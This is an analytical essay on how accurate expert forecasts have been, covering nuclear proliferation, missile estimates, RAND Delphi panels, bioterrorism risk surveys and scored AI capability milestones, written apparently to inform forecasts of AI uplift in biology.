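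The timing of government decisions is also hard to predict. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not test again or declare itself a nuclear power until 1998. According to Yusuf, virtually nobody expected it to do so that year. More information about Indian laboratories would not have helped forecasters much, because they were unsure what a newly elected government would do.

The forecasts may have been too high because governments acted on the warnings. Kennedy wanted a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and one was in force by 1970. Yusuf thinks that American and Soviet promises to defend their allies held some countries back. He also finds that most of the countries on the lists never started a weapons programme, so later efforts to stop such programmes can't explain all the misses. How much the warnings reduced the spread remains unknown, because no one can observe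 what would have happened without the treaty.

Experts on nuclear proliferation may have been slow to learn from countries that decided against nuclear weapons. Potter, in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, argues that many forecasts of a "cascade" of new nuclear states make poor use of research on why countries gave up the bomb. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, thinks the problem is deeper because US experts and policymakers have interpreted both the nuclear past and future through a single "proliferation paradigm". If he is right, these experts could agree closely on a forecast and all be wrong.

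In 2009, Yusuf predicted at most modest proliferation by 2020 and thought the nuclear world might look much as it already did, because past forecasts had so consistently exaggerated proliferation. No new country had the bomb by 2020. His forecast was close to "no change" and was more accurate than most of the expert forecasts he reviewed.

Applying the same discount to forecasts of AI uplift would be a mistake. A country gets a bomb only after its leaders decide to build one, and the work then takes years. But a general-purpose AI model could become able to help a beginner as a side effect of being trained to be better at biology, without anyone deciding that it should.

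### Long-range missiles

US intelligence made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. In 1957 it expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can fly more than 5,500 km, by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had four. Yusuf also cites a CIA review of forecasts made between 1974 and 1986, which found that analysts had expected at least 10 of 17 Soviet weapon systems to enter service earlier than they did. But the Americans underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles throughout the Cold War.

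By the 1990s the main question was when a smaller power might have a missile that could reach the United States. Three official answers in four years appeared to conflict because they used different definitions.

In 1995 the US intelligence agencies concluded that no country other than the established nuclear powers would develop or acquire a missile that could threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada within 15 years. Critics in Congress thought this complacent and set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. In July 1998 the commission concluded that North Korea and Iran could each inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. It added that the United States might not know when a country had made such a decision. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which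 many people took as proof that the commission was right.

In 1999 the agencies issued a new estimate, which now expected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. The agencies had also changed their method. They included Alaska and Hawaii, which are closer to North Korea than the other states are. They counted a missile from its first successful flight test rather than from its deployment. And they gave more prominence to what countries could do, as opposed to what they were likely to do. Each change would have made the threat appear sooner even if nothing had happened in North Korea.

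North Korea first tested an ICBM in July 2017, and that November it tested one with enough range to reach the whole US mainland. It has since flown larger missiles and solid-fuel ones, which crews can launch at shorter notice. It has fired its ICBMs steeply upwards to land in nearby seas, so it has not shown that a warhead would survive a full-range flight. Iran put its first satellite into orbit in 2009 with a rocket that used some of the same technology as an ICBM, but it had not tested an ICBM by 2025. The American invasion of 2003 ended any prospect of Iraq building an ICBM.

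The 1995 estimate was therefore correct on its own terms, since its 15 years ran out in 2010. North Korea first tested an ICBM about 18 months after the end of 2015, but in December 2012 it had put a satellite into orbit with a rocket that some analysts thought it could convert into an ICBM. Whether the 1999 estimate's "most likely" came true depends on whether such a rocket counts. Its "probably" for Iran was wrong. Yusuf mentions a 2001 study that gave all three countries 10 to 15 years, which was about a year too early for North Korea and wrong for the other two.

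The Rumsfeld Commission's forecast can't be scored. The commission was wrong by about 14 years if North Korea's leaders had decided on an ICBM by 1998, but right if they decided in 2012. It counted from a decision that outsiders might never observe, so no arrival date could have contradicted it. The forecast may still have been useful to a planner who wanted to know how little warning to expect, but it gave no probability that North Korea would make that decision. American officials still make forecasts that depend on such a decision. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could have a militarily viable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to pursue one.

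Forecasts of China's arsenal differed even more. In 1999 the intelligence agencies expected China to have tens of missiles capable of reaching the United States by 2015, while a congressional committee warned that an aggressive programme could give it more than 1,000 warheads on ICBMs. China had not then chosen to pursue such a programme. In 2015 the Pentagon counted 50 to 60 Chinese ICBMs.

### RAND's panels of 1964

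These cases are famous partly because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. To measure that, someone has to score a whole set of forecasts.

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), published by RAND, contains one of the first large sets of expert forecasts. They used the Delphi method to question six panels about science, population, automation, space, war and weapons, up to fifty years ahead. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and roughly half of those 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14 or 15 replies per round. The main result for each development was the median of the dates by which respondents gave it an even chance of happening.

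The report includes these forecasts, which are among those with clear enough outcomes to check:

| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | Achieved by 2000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Yes, in 1969 |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | No |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | No |
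| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | No |

Gordon and Helmer also combined the panels' answers into pictures of the world in 1984 and 2000. The panels expected that by 1984 there would be a permanent base on the Moon, people would have flown past Mars and Venus, and ground-launched missiles would be quite effective against ICBMs. None of this happened. They correctly expected falling birth rates, organ transplants and a worldwide satellite network by then, although whether transplants were "common practice" is open to interpretation.

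The space panel's members agreed closely about events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable the members expected to keep. The panel understood the engineers' plans correctly, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. But it misjudged politicians' intentions. The United States stopped sending astronauts to the Moon in 1972 and decided not to pay for a base there.

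Gordon and Helmer tried to deal with this problem for weapons by asking when each system would be ready if current policy continued and when it would be ready after a crash programme. In the last round they asked for a single date that allowed for the chance of a crash programme. The median for that date should have fallen between the medians for the other two, but for a few weapons it was later than both. Gordon and Helmer suspected that respondents in the earlier rounds had assumed a decision to go ahead without saying so.

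The population panel is the easiest to compare with a baseline. It expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the true figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Assuming continued growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given about 6.4 billion for 2000, an error of 0.3 billion compared with the panel's 1 billion. The panel knew about the trend but forecast slower growth, mainly because of birth control. It was right that growth would slow but expected this far too soon.

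Many of the other forecasts are too vague to score. One was about the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs to change personality. A judge who counted antidepressants would say it came true, but one who took "specific changes in personality characteristics" literally might not. The panel's median answer moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over successive rounds. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and some respondents had changed, so they couldn't say what caused the 67-year shift. The final range of answers was much narrower than the first, and readers could easily have mistaken this for growing knowledge.

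Gordon and Helmer published their forecasts together in advance, which at least left little room for anyone to select only the successes afterwards. They did not claim that the forecasts were reliable, only that explicit judgements were better than the unspoken guesses planners would otherwise use. Others have defended long-range forecasts in similar terms. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* proposes judging them by how well they separate unavoidable uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty, and the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also argues that a forecast need not be accurate to be successful. This is reasonable for a planner exploring possibilities, but a client who must have safeguards ready by a certain year needs the forecast date to be roughly right.

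### Three-quarters right, or one in seven

Two studies of technology forecasts seem to disagree sharply about long-range accuracy. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found an average accuracy of 0.76. They report that *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found a success rate of only 14% for forecasts 11 or more years ahead.

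Kott and Perconti, two senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, looked for publications from the 1990s that forecast military technology for 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements in their own fields, with at least four judges for each statement. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had fully tested such a system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. Judges could also give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true".

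The hit rate depends on how much credit a partial success earns:

| What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|
| A score above 0.5 | 59 of 81 (73%) |
| Average score, with partial credit | 0.76 |
| A score of 0.5 or more | 66 of 81 (81%) |
| Real progress and continuing research, even without a working system | At least 72 of 81 (89%) |

The last of these is much too lenient for judging forecasts of when a capability will arrive. By that standard, a 1950s forecast of fusion power by 1980 would have counted as a success. The first three are close together, so partial credit doesn't explain why the record looks good.

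The more serious leniency is that a forecast counted as correct if the system arrived at any time before the deadline, even before the forecast was made. One of the 81 statements was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, which Soviet tanks had done since the 1980s. Kott and Perconti did not report how many of the technologies already existed when the forecasts were made, so it is impossible to tell how much more accurate the forecasts were than a prediction of no change.

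They also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress into a plain statement that it would be. This let them score the forecasts as true or false, but it discarded the probabilities, so the study can't be used to judge whether the forecasters were well calibrated. They published in 2018, two years before the deadline, so a system that was missing then might still have appeared in time, and the few forecasts that something would *not* exist by 2020 could still have proved wrong.

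Hindsight may also have affected the choice of sources. Kott and Perconti sensibly excluded works with vague predictions or no clear date, but they were searching some twenty years later, when people had had time to forget the worst forecasts. They call the novel's accuracy uncanny. They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the results don't directly cover the technologies with the greatest potential for mass harm.

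Fye and colleagues used a stricter rule. As Kott and Perconti explain it, a forecast had to name a year, and the event had to occur within 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after that year. For example, a forecast made in 1996 that a weapon would appear in 2016 has a horizon of 20 years, so the weapon had to appear within six years of 2016, between 2010 and 2022. If it had appeared in 2005, Fye and colleagues would have counted the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would have given full marks to a forecast that the weapon would exist by 2016.

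The two sets of forecasts don't overlap in horizon either, because Fye and colleagues removed horizons of more than 20 years as outliers. Kott and Perconti asked whether something existed by a deadline, while Fye and colleagues asked whether the date was about right, so comparing their results doesn't show that forecasts improve after 20 years. For horizons of up to ten years, Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38% to 39%. These figures are more relevant than Kott and Perconti's 0.76 to a client who wants to know when a capability will arrive.

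Fye and colleagues also compared forecasting methods. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate, while expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting *if* something will occur and quantitative methods are best at predicting *when*. The claim about experts is weaker than it sounds, because experts can have many of their forecasts come true by choosing safe ones, and people seldom publish forecasts that a technology will never arrive.

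The conclusion can also be reconciled with Parenté and colleagues' 1984 experiment, in which Delphi improved predictions of when events would happen but not of whether they would. The experiment measured how much experts' answers improved between rounds. Experts could start out poor at predicting dates, improve with feedback and still be less accurate than a trend line.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This is some evidence against the view that experts consistently expect technology too soon or too late, and against correcting every forecast in the same direction. They also found that forecasts in government documents took more interpretation to score than others but succeeded about as often.

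A full list of forecasts published in advance is the fairest check on selective memory. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" meant a probability of 80% or more, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. Kott and Perconti call their own result broadly consistent with Albright's, but it matches only Albright's result for computers and communications, where about 80% of the forecasts were correct.

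They also cite a study of 18 forecasts made in 1981 about mental health care in 2011. Thirteen were right. Half the forecasts predicted that something would happen and half that it would not, which makes the test unusually balanced. Even so, someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

In all three of the larger scorings, forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than other forecasts. In Kott and Perconti's study, the average score was 0.87 for sensors, communications and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because their costs and capabilities were already following steady trends in 1967. AI uplift in a wet lab depends on both software and physical work, so it is unclear which of these records is the better guide.

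None of the three studies measured how often forecasters failed to mention a technology that did arrive. Under Kott and Perconti's scoring rule, a forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor improvements but missed a critical new weapon would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, and point out that a country that overlooks a critical weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. Gordon and Helmer also accepted that their panels could not be expected to foresee unanticipated breakthroughs.

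## Biological weapons before AI became the concern

Analysts have both underestimated and overestimated biological weapons programmes. Western intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme, and in 2002 US agencies described an Iraqi one that no longer existed. Forecasts of biological terrorism have been more one-sided. Experts gave large attacks substantial probabilities, but none is known to have happened.

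Assessing a secret programme means working out what people can already do, but forecasting an attack also means predicting what they will decide to do. The same is true of forecasting a country's first atomic bomb.

### What the Soviet Union and Iraq had

The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect in 1975, while secretly expanding its programme. US officials suspected this, especially after an outbreak of disease near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA consulted, found that explanation plausible. In 1994 he and his colleagues published evidence that the outbreak had come from the laboratory.

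Western agencies were right that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they had little idea of its size. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. He and a second defector, who left in 1992, described a network that employed tens of thousands of people. By the usual account, it was about ten times larger than Western analysts had thought.

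Later historians mostly blame the programme's cover. Much of the work took place inside a nominally civilian organisation, and a satellite photograph can't show whether a plant makes vaccines or weapons. Analysts had nothing like a nuclear test to detect, so they depended on a few insiders for information.

The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 depended on an unreliable insider. It judged that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active, and that most of it was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had apparently destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. The group found no direct evidence of military biological work after 1996.

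In 2004 the US Senate Intelligence Committee blamed the failure on groupthink and "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. In 2005 a presidential commission found that the biological estimate had relied almost entirely on one Iraqi refugee, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. The many analysts who agreed with one another were therefore largely repeating a single source. The commission also found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

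Analysts had missed Iraq's hidden weapons programmes before, and their determination not to miss them again contributed to the overestimate. But the same commission found that US intelligence in those years had underestimated how far al-Qaeda's biological work in Afghanistan had advanced.

Experts still disagree about how much states' biological research should worry other governments. CGSR (2026), a bibliography from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises two views. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argued in October 2025 that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new national weapons programmes. Robert Kadlec is more alarmed and wants governments to treat the spread of high-containment laboratories and opaque state-linked research as a security problem.

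### Three forecasts of an attack

In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported an average answer of 19.7% for the next five years and 32.6% for the next ten. The medians were lower, at 10% and 20%, because a minority gave very high answers.

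Lugar stressed that this was not a scientific poll. He had chosen experts whose opinions he valued, and he wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons. The panel shared his concern. Sixty-six of 84 thought their own country spent too little on preventing the spread, and nobody thought it spent too much.

In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by Congress, warned in *World at Risk* (2008) that, unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It added that they were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The commission had deliberated for six months and interviewed more than 250 people, according to Government Technology's *Report to Congress Nuclear and Biological*, but *The bioscience revolution & the biological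 weapons threat* notes that *World at Risk* arguably did not substantiate the forecast.

The third forecast came from *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015), a Delphi study by Boddie, Watson and colleagues. They wanted to know how likely biological attacks were before judging how much risk legitimate research added. On average, their panel put the probability of a large-scale attack within ten years at just under 60%, though individual answers differed widely.

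| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, five years | Biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | Early 2010 | Average 19.7%, median 10% | No known case |
| Lugar, ten years | The same | Early 2015 | Average 32.6%, median 20% | No known case |
| Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism | Terrorist use of any weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | Over 50% | Not in the sense intended |
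| Boddie and colleagues | Large-scale biological attack | 2025 | Average just under 60% | No known case |

The commission's forecast needs the qualification because US criminal law defines "weapon of mass destruction" broadly. In April 2013 prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one, a pressure-cooker bomb. That same month someone mailed letters containing a toxin to the US president and a senator, but the letters killed nobody. Someone reading the forecast literally could count either event as fulfilling it, though neither resembles the catastrophe the commission was warning about.

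The commission's condition also meant that, if no attack came, its members could say that the world had acted. But in January 2010 they gave the US government an F for its preparations to respond to a biological attack, so they judged that at least part of the necessary action was missing. That week, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010), they again asserted that a society-changing attack was highly likely within four years.

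The forecast also changed as other people repeated it. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011) reported "more likely than not" as "very likely". Discover's *Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says* turned a forecast about any weapon of mass destruction into one about biological weapons. There could be a 51% chance of an attack with some weapon of mass destruction and a much lower chance of a biological attack.

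### What a quiet decade shows

One decade without an attack can't discredit a forecast of 30% or 60%, because those forecasts imply a 70% and a 40% chance of no attack. It is still some evidence for a lower risk. Someone who initially thought the true probability was equally likely to be 5% or 30% should, after ten years without an attack, put about 58% on the lower figure. If the choice was between 5% and 60%, they should put about 70% on the lower figure. But four of Lugar's 79 respondents had put the ten-year risk at 97% or more, and they were almost certainly wrong.

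The estimates for Lugar's five-year period averaged 20%, so five years without an attack was the most likely outcome. Arms Control Wonk (2009) therefore demanded too much of the estimates when it suggested, shortly before the period ended, that 2010 would have to be gruesome for them to be valid.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, make a related mistake. They judge the experts' predictions poor partly because so few answered 0%, but the absence of an attack doesn't make 0% the right forecast. They also apply the five-year answers to later five-year periods, which the experts had not been asked about.

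Two decades without an attack are stronger evidence than one. If the chance of an attack was 33% in the first decade and 60% in the second, the chance of no attack in either was about 27%, compared with about 90% if the chance of an attack was 5% in each. The absence of attacks was therefore about three times as likely under the lower estimates, which is suggestive but far from proof. The forecasts also weren't fully independent, because Graham Allison, a Harvard specialist in nuclear terrorism, answered Lugar's survey and later sat on the commission.

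In the same survey, Lugar asked how many countries would join the nuclear club. The median answer for the next twenty years was six, and only three of 63 respondents expected fewer than two. Only North Korea has joined. The panel shared this error and was fairly confident in it, so it is stronger evidence of the panel's pessimism than the absence of a biological attack is.

A baseline for biological terrorism is harder to find. One standard method, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of something that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three decades without a mass-casualty biological attack by terrorists, the rule gives a 1 in 5 chance of one in the next decade, the same as Lugar's median. Starting the record earlier, so that it covers ten such decades, lowers the estimate to 1 in 12, less than half the first figure.

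Another approach is to extrapolate from the sizes of past attacks. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) gives a 2.3% chance, with a plausible range of 0% to 8.5%, that a chemical or biological attack as deadly as 11 September 2001 would have occurred during the roughly four decades of records. That threshold is far higher than "numerous fatalities". The paper urges strong caution about using historical estimates as forecasts.

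Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of recorded incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological attacks have no comparable database and must reason about attacks that have not occurred. As with nuclear proliferation, experts' warnings may also have helped to prevent the attacks they predicted.

People used the survey's numbers even though the evidence behind them was weak. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited Lugar's survey, only 14 of which criticised its methods or results. Lugar's report had also put the combined risk of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks as high as 50% over five years. Booker and colleagues could not work out where that figure came from. A year later, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, still cited the figure as the experts' estimate.

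### Bioweapons forecasts that run to 2050

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and experts tried to change each other's minds about catastrophic risks, asked more precise questions. It specified numbers of deaths and separated attacks by states from attacks by other groups. Bridget Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports these median forecasts of the number of attacks by 2050:

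| Attacks by 2050 | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 deaths, by non-state groups | 2 | 1 |
| At least 1,000 deaths, by states | 1.4 | 1 |
| At least 100,000 deaths, by non-state groups | 0 | 0.038 |
| At least 100,000 deaths, by states | 0 | 0.15 |

Forecasts for 2050 cannot be fully scored yet, and the absence of attacks with at least 1,000 deaths since 2022 barely distinguishes the two groups. If such attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the experts' total of 3.4 by 2050 implies about a 60% chance of none by the end of 2026, and the superforecasters' total of 2 implies about 74%. Two other biological questions were due to resolve in 2024, but they concerned malaria deaths and vaccines, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast weapons use.

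The experts' median forecast was zero attacks causing 100,000 deaths by 2050, yet they gave a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The superforecasters gave 4%. The experts' two answers could be consistent if they expected the danger to come after 2050 or from accidents. Bridget Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with the particular routes to disaster. Some may also have answered zero because they thought it the most likely number of attacks, even if they considered one attack quite possible.

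The expert group had only 14 members, eight of them graduate students. Its members disagreed with the superforecasters, and with each other, about whether the historical record should include suspected or attempted attacks or only confirmed ones. Most counted only confirmed attacks, which left a starting rate of zero for nearly every question.

### Why the National Academies ranked capabilities without dating them

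In 2018 the US National Academies published *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a report for the Defense Department on what new methods of engineering organisms might let an attacker do. The department had asked when concerns might develop, but the expert committee instead ranked about a dozen capabilities by how much they should worry the government at the time.

The ranking combined four considerations: how easy the technology was to use, how well the result would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how well defences could cope. It therefore didn't forecast when each capability would arrive. A capability could rank low, for example, either because it was decades away or because it would make a bad weapon.

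For future changes, the committee listed technical bottlenecks and the developments that might remove them. It noted where commercial demand was likely to drive progress, but some bottlenecks needed scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict. Officials therefore knew what to monitor, but not how soon new defences had to be ready. Nobody can score a ranking by level of concern against later events.

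*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a 2026 Delphi study of experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, also ranked biological threats by concern. Its panel included specialists in biosafety and biosecurity but not in the technologies converging with biology, so it would have been poorly placed to predict when those threats would emerge.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

Many forecasts of biological terrorism assumed that weapons would spread the way scientific information did. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, disputed this in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argued that the main obstacle was the need for tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and from experienced colleagues and cannot fully write down. A written procedure may omit the small adjustments that make it work, often because the people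 who wrote it don't realise they are making them.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past weapons programmes and interviewed scientists who had worked in them. Higher spending did not reliably bring success. Righetti cites estimates from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion, the United States $700 million, Iraq $80 million and South Africa $30 million. Even the Soviet programme struggled to transfer work between sites. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blamed poor management and the secrecy that kept specialists from learning from each other. Terrorist groups have to be even more secretive. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and educated members, but its biological attacks failed.

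If she is right, analysts who count equipment and published papers will tend to overestimate what a group can do. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* similarly criticises many intelligence assessments for emphasising narrow technical details over social and scientific conditions. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* adds that policymakers have seldom analysed who the attackers would be, what they would want or what skills they would have, and cites the 2008 commission's forecast as an example.

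Tacit knowledge is a barrier for beginners, but it offers little protection against someone who already has it, and attackers may be able to recruit such a person. The commission accepted that terrorist groups lacked the necessary ability, but feared that they would find scientists willing to help. An insider could also act without a group. The FBI concluded that a US government scientist had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial.

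Others reply that technology reduces the skill required. Commercial kits, automation and specialist services can replace work that once took years of training, and most teams in the 2022 tournament expected technology to increase the number of people able to make dangerous pathogens. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases mostly predate these changes. Her supporters answer that new techniques require tacit knowledge of their own, and that a beginner may still fail with a tool that a trained biologist finds easy. Righetti notes that published sources still differ on how hard the work is.

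Historical cases probably can't settle whether information or manual skill is the main barrier. There were only a few programmes, and they differed in money, management and aims as well as skill. Groups that never tried leave no evidence of whether they could have succeeded. Better instructions should greatly improve beginners' results in a wet lab if information is the main barrier, but should help much less if manual skill is, unless they can also teach the skill. Researchers began to test this directly only when they gave beginners AI models to work with.

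## Forecasts of AI capabilities, scored

Forecasts of AI capabilities are much easier to score than forecasts of biological attacks, because researchers have predicted dates for specific tasks and developers publish new results every few months. Forecasters have erred in both directions, but AI progress in language, mathematics and hacking has mostly been faster than they expected.

### Milestones from the 2016 survey

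Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) collected one of the first large sets of dated AI forecasts for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey listed 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, and each researcher gave dates for a few of them.

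In February 2023, Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 milestones AI had publicly achieved. The table compares the median forecasts for eight milestones with those judgements, but uses more exact or later dates for poker and for the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American university students.

| Milestone | Median forecast | When AI reached it |
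|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Transcribe noisy speech as well as a typical person | 2024 | By February 2023 |
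| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | By February 2023 |
| Turn a video of a scene into one from a different angle | 2028 | By February 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 |

Some of these outcomes are debatable. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player tables in 2019, but nobody entered it in the World Series. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active StarCraft players the same year, but DeepMind did not show that it could beat the very best players half the time. AlphaStar might still have qualified, because the survey counted a milestone as feasible if a top laboratory could reach it within a year. The Putnam result is clearer, because in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90.

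Over all 32 milestones, the researchers did reasonably well. Levermore judged that AI had reached ten and estimated that the forecasts implied about nine. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.31 for someone who predicted that AI would reach none of them. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known in advance that 31% was the right figure. This suggests that the researchers judged the overall pace better than which milestones would come first. AI had reached four of the eight milestones to which they gave at least an even chance, and six of the other 24.

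Levermore's method was slightly unfair to the researchers. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore scored them as if they had given it only a 10% chance within five and a half years.

Levermore also rescored the forecasts with every predicted wait lengthened or shortened by a factor of 1.5. Lengthening the waits worsened the score to about 0.27, and shortening them worsened it to 0.29. So as of early 2023, there was no sign that the researchers were generally too early or too late, though they had expected too little progress in writing text and code and too much in games and robotics.

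### Mathematics

The researchers' largest errors, measured in years, were in mathematics. In 2016 the typical researcher gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam students within 15 years, but AI did it in less than ten.

The researchers gave an even later even-chance date, about 2060, for AI routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals. They were less sure about this milestone, though, and the typical researcher gave it a 10% chance within ten years, by mid-2026. In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, reported that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples. This may not meet the milestone, because the 2016 wording required AI to work routinely and autonomously and to come up with the theorems itself. If it does, the median date was more than thirty years too late, but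 the researchers had given some chance to the milestone being met this early. The Putnam forecast was off by fewer years but was probably the worse forecast.

By 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, researchers had shifted to an earlier median date for AI proving publishable theorems, about 2045. They expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. An AI-assisted proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in November 2026.

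The 2023 question was about AI solving such a problem without further human input, so an assisted proof may not count. But the 2050 forecast would be about right only if AI took more than twenty years to get from assisted proofs to unassisted ones.

Researchers had been revising their forecasts in the right direction, but slowly. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report that researchers surveyed in 2019 expected several near-term milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but only 21 of the 32 repeated milestones moved earlier, while 11 moved later. The average date moved one year earlier.

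### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the forecasts of bioweapons attacks by 2050, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and domain experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

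By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
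| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An expert who gave a 43.5% chance to an event that then happened was hardly wrong, but a forecast of 2.3% was a large error. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

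All four results depended on better language models, so the results count as little more than one surprise. Participants had stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they mostly failed to predict the progress that followed.

The two Olympiad forecasts have similar Brier scores, 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, but the difference between the forecasts might have mattered much more to a client. If precautions were worth taking at any probability above 5%, only the experts' forecast would have justified them.

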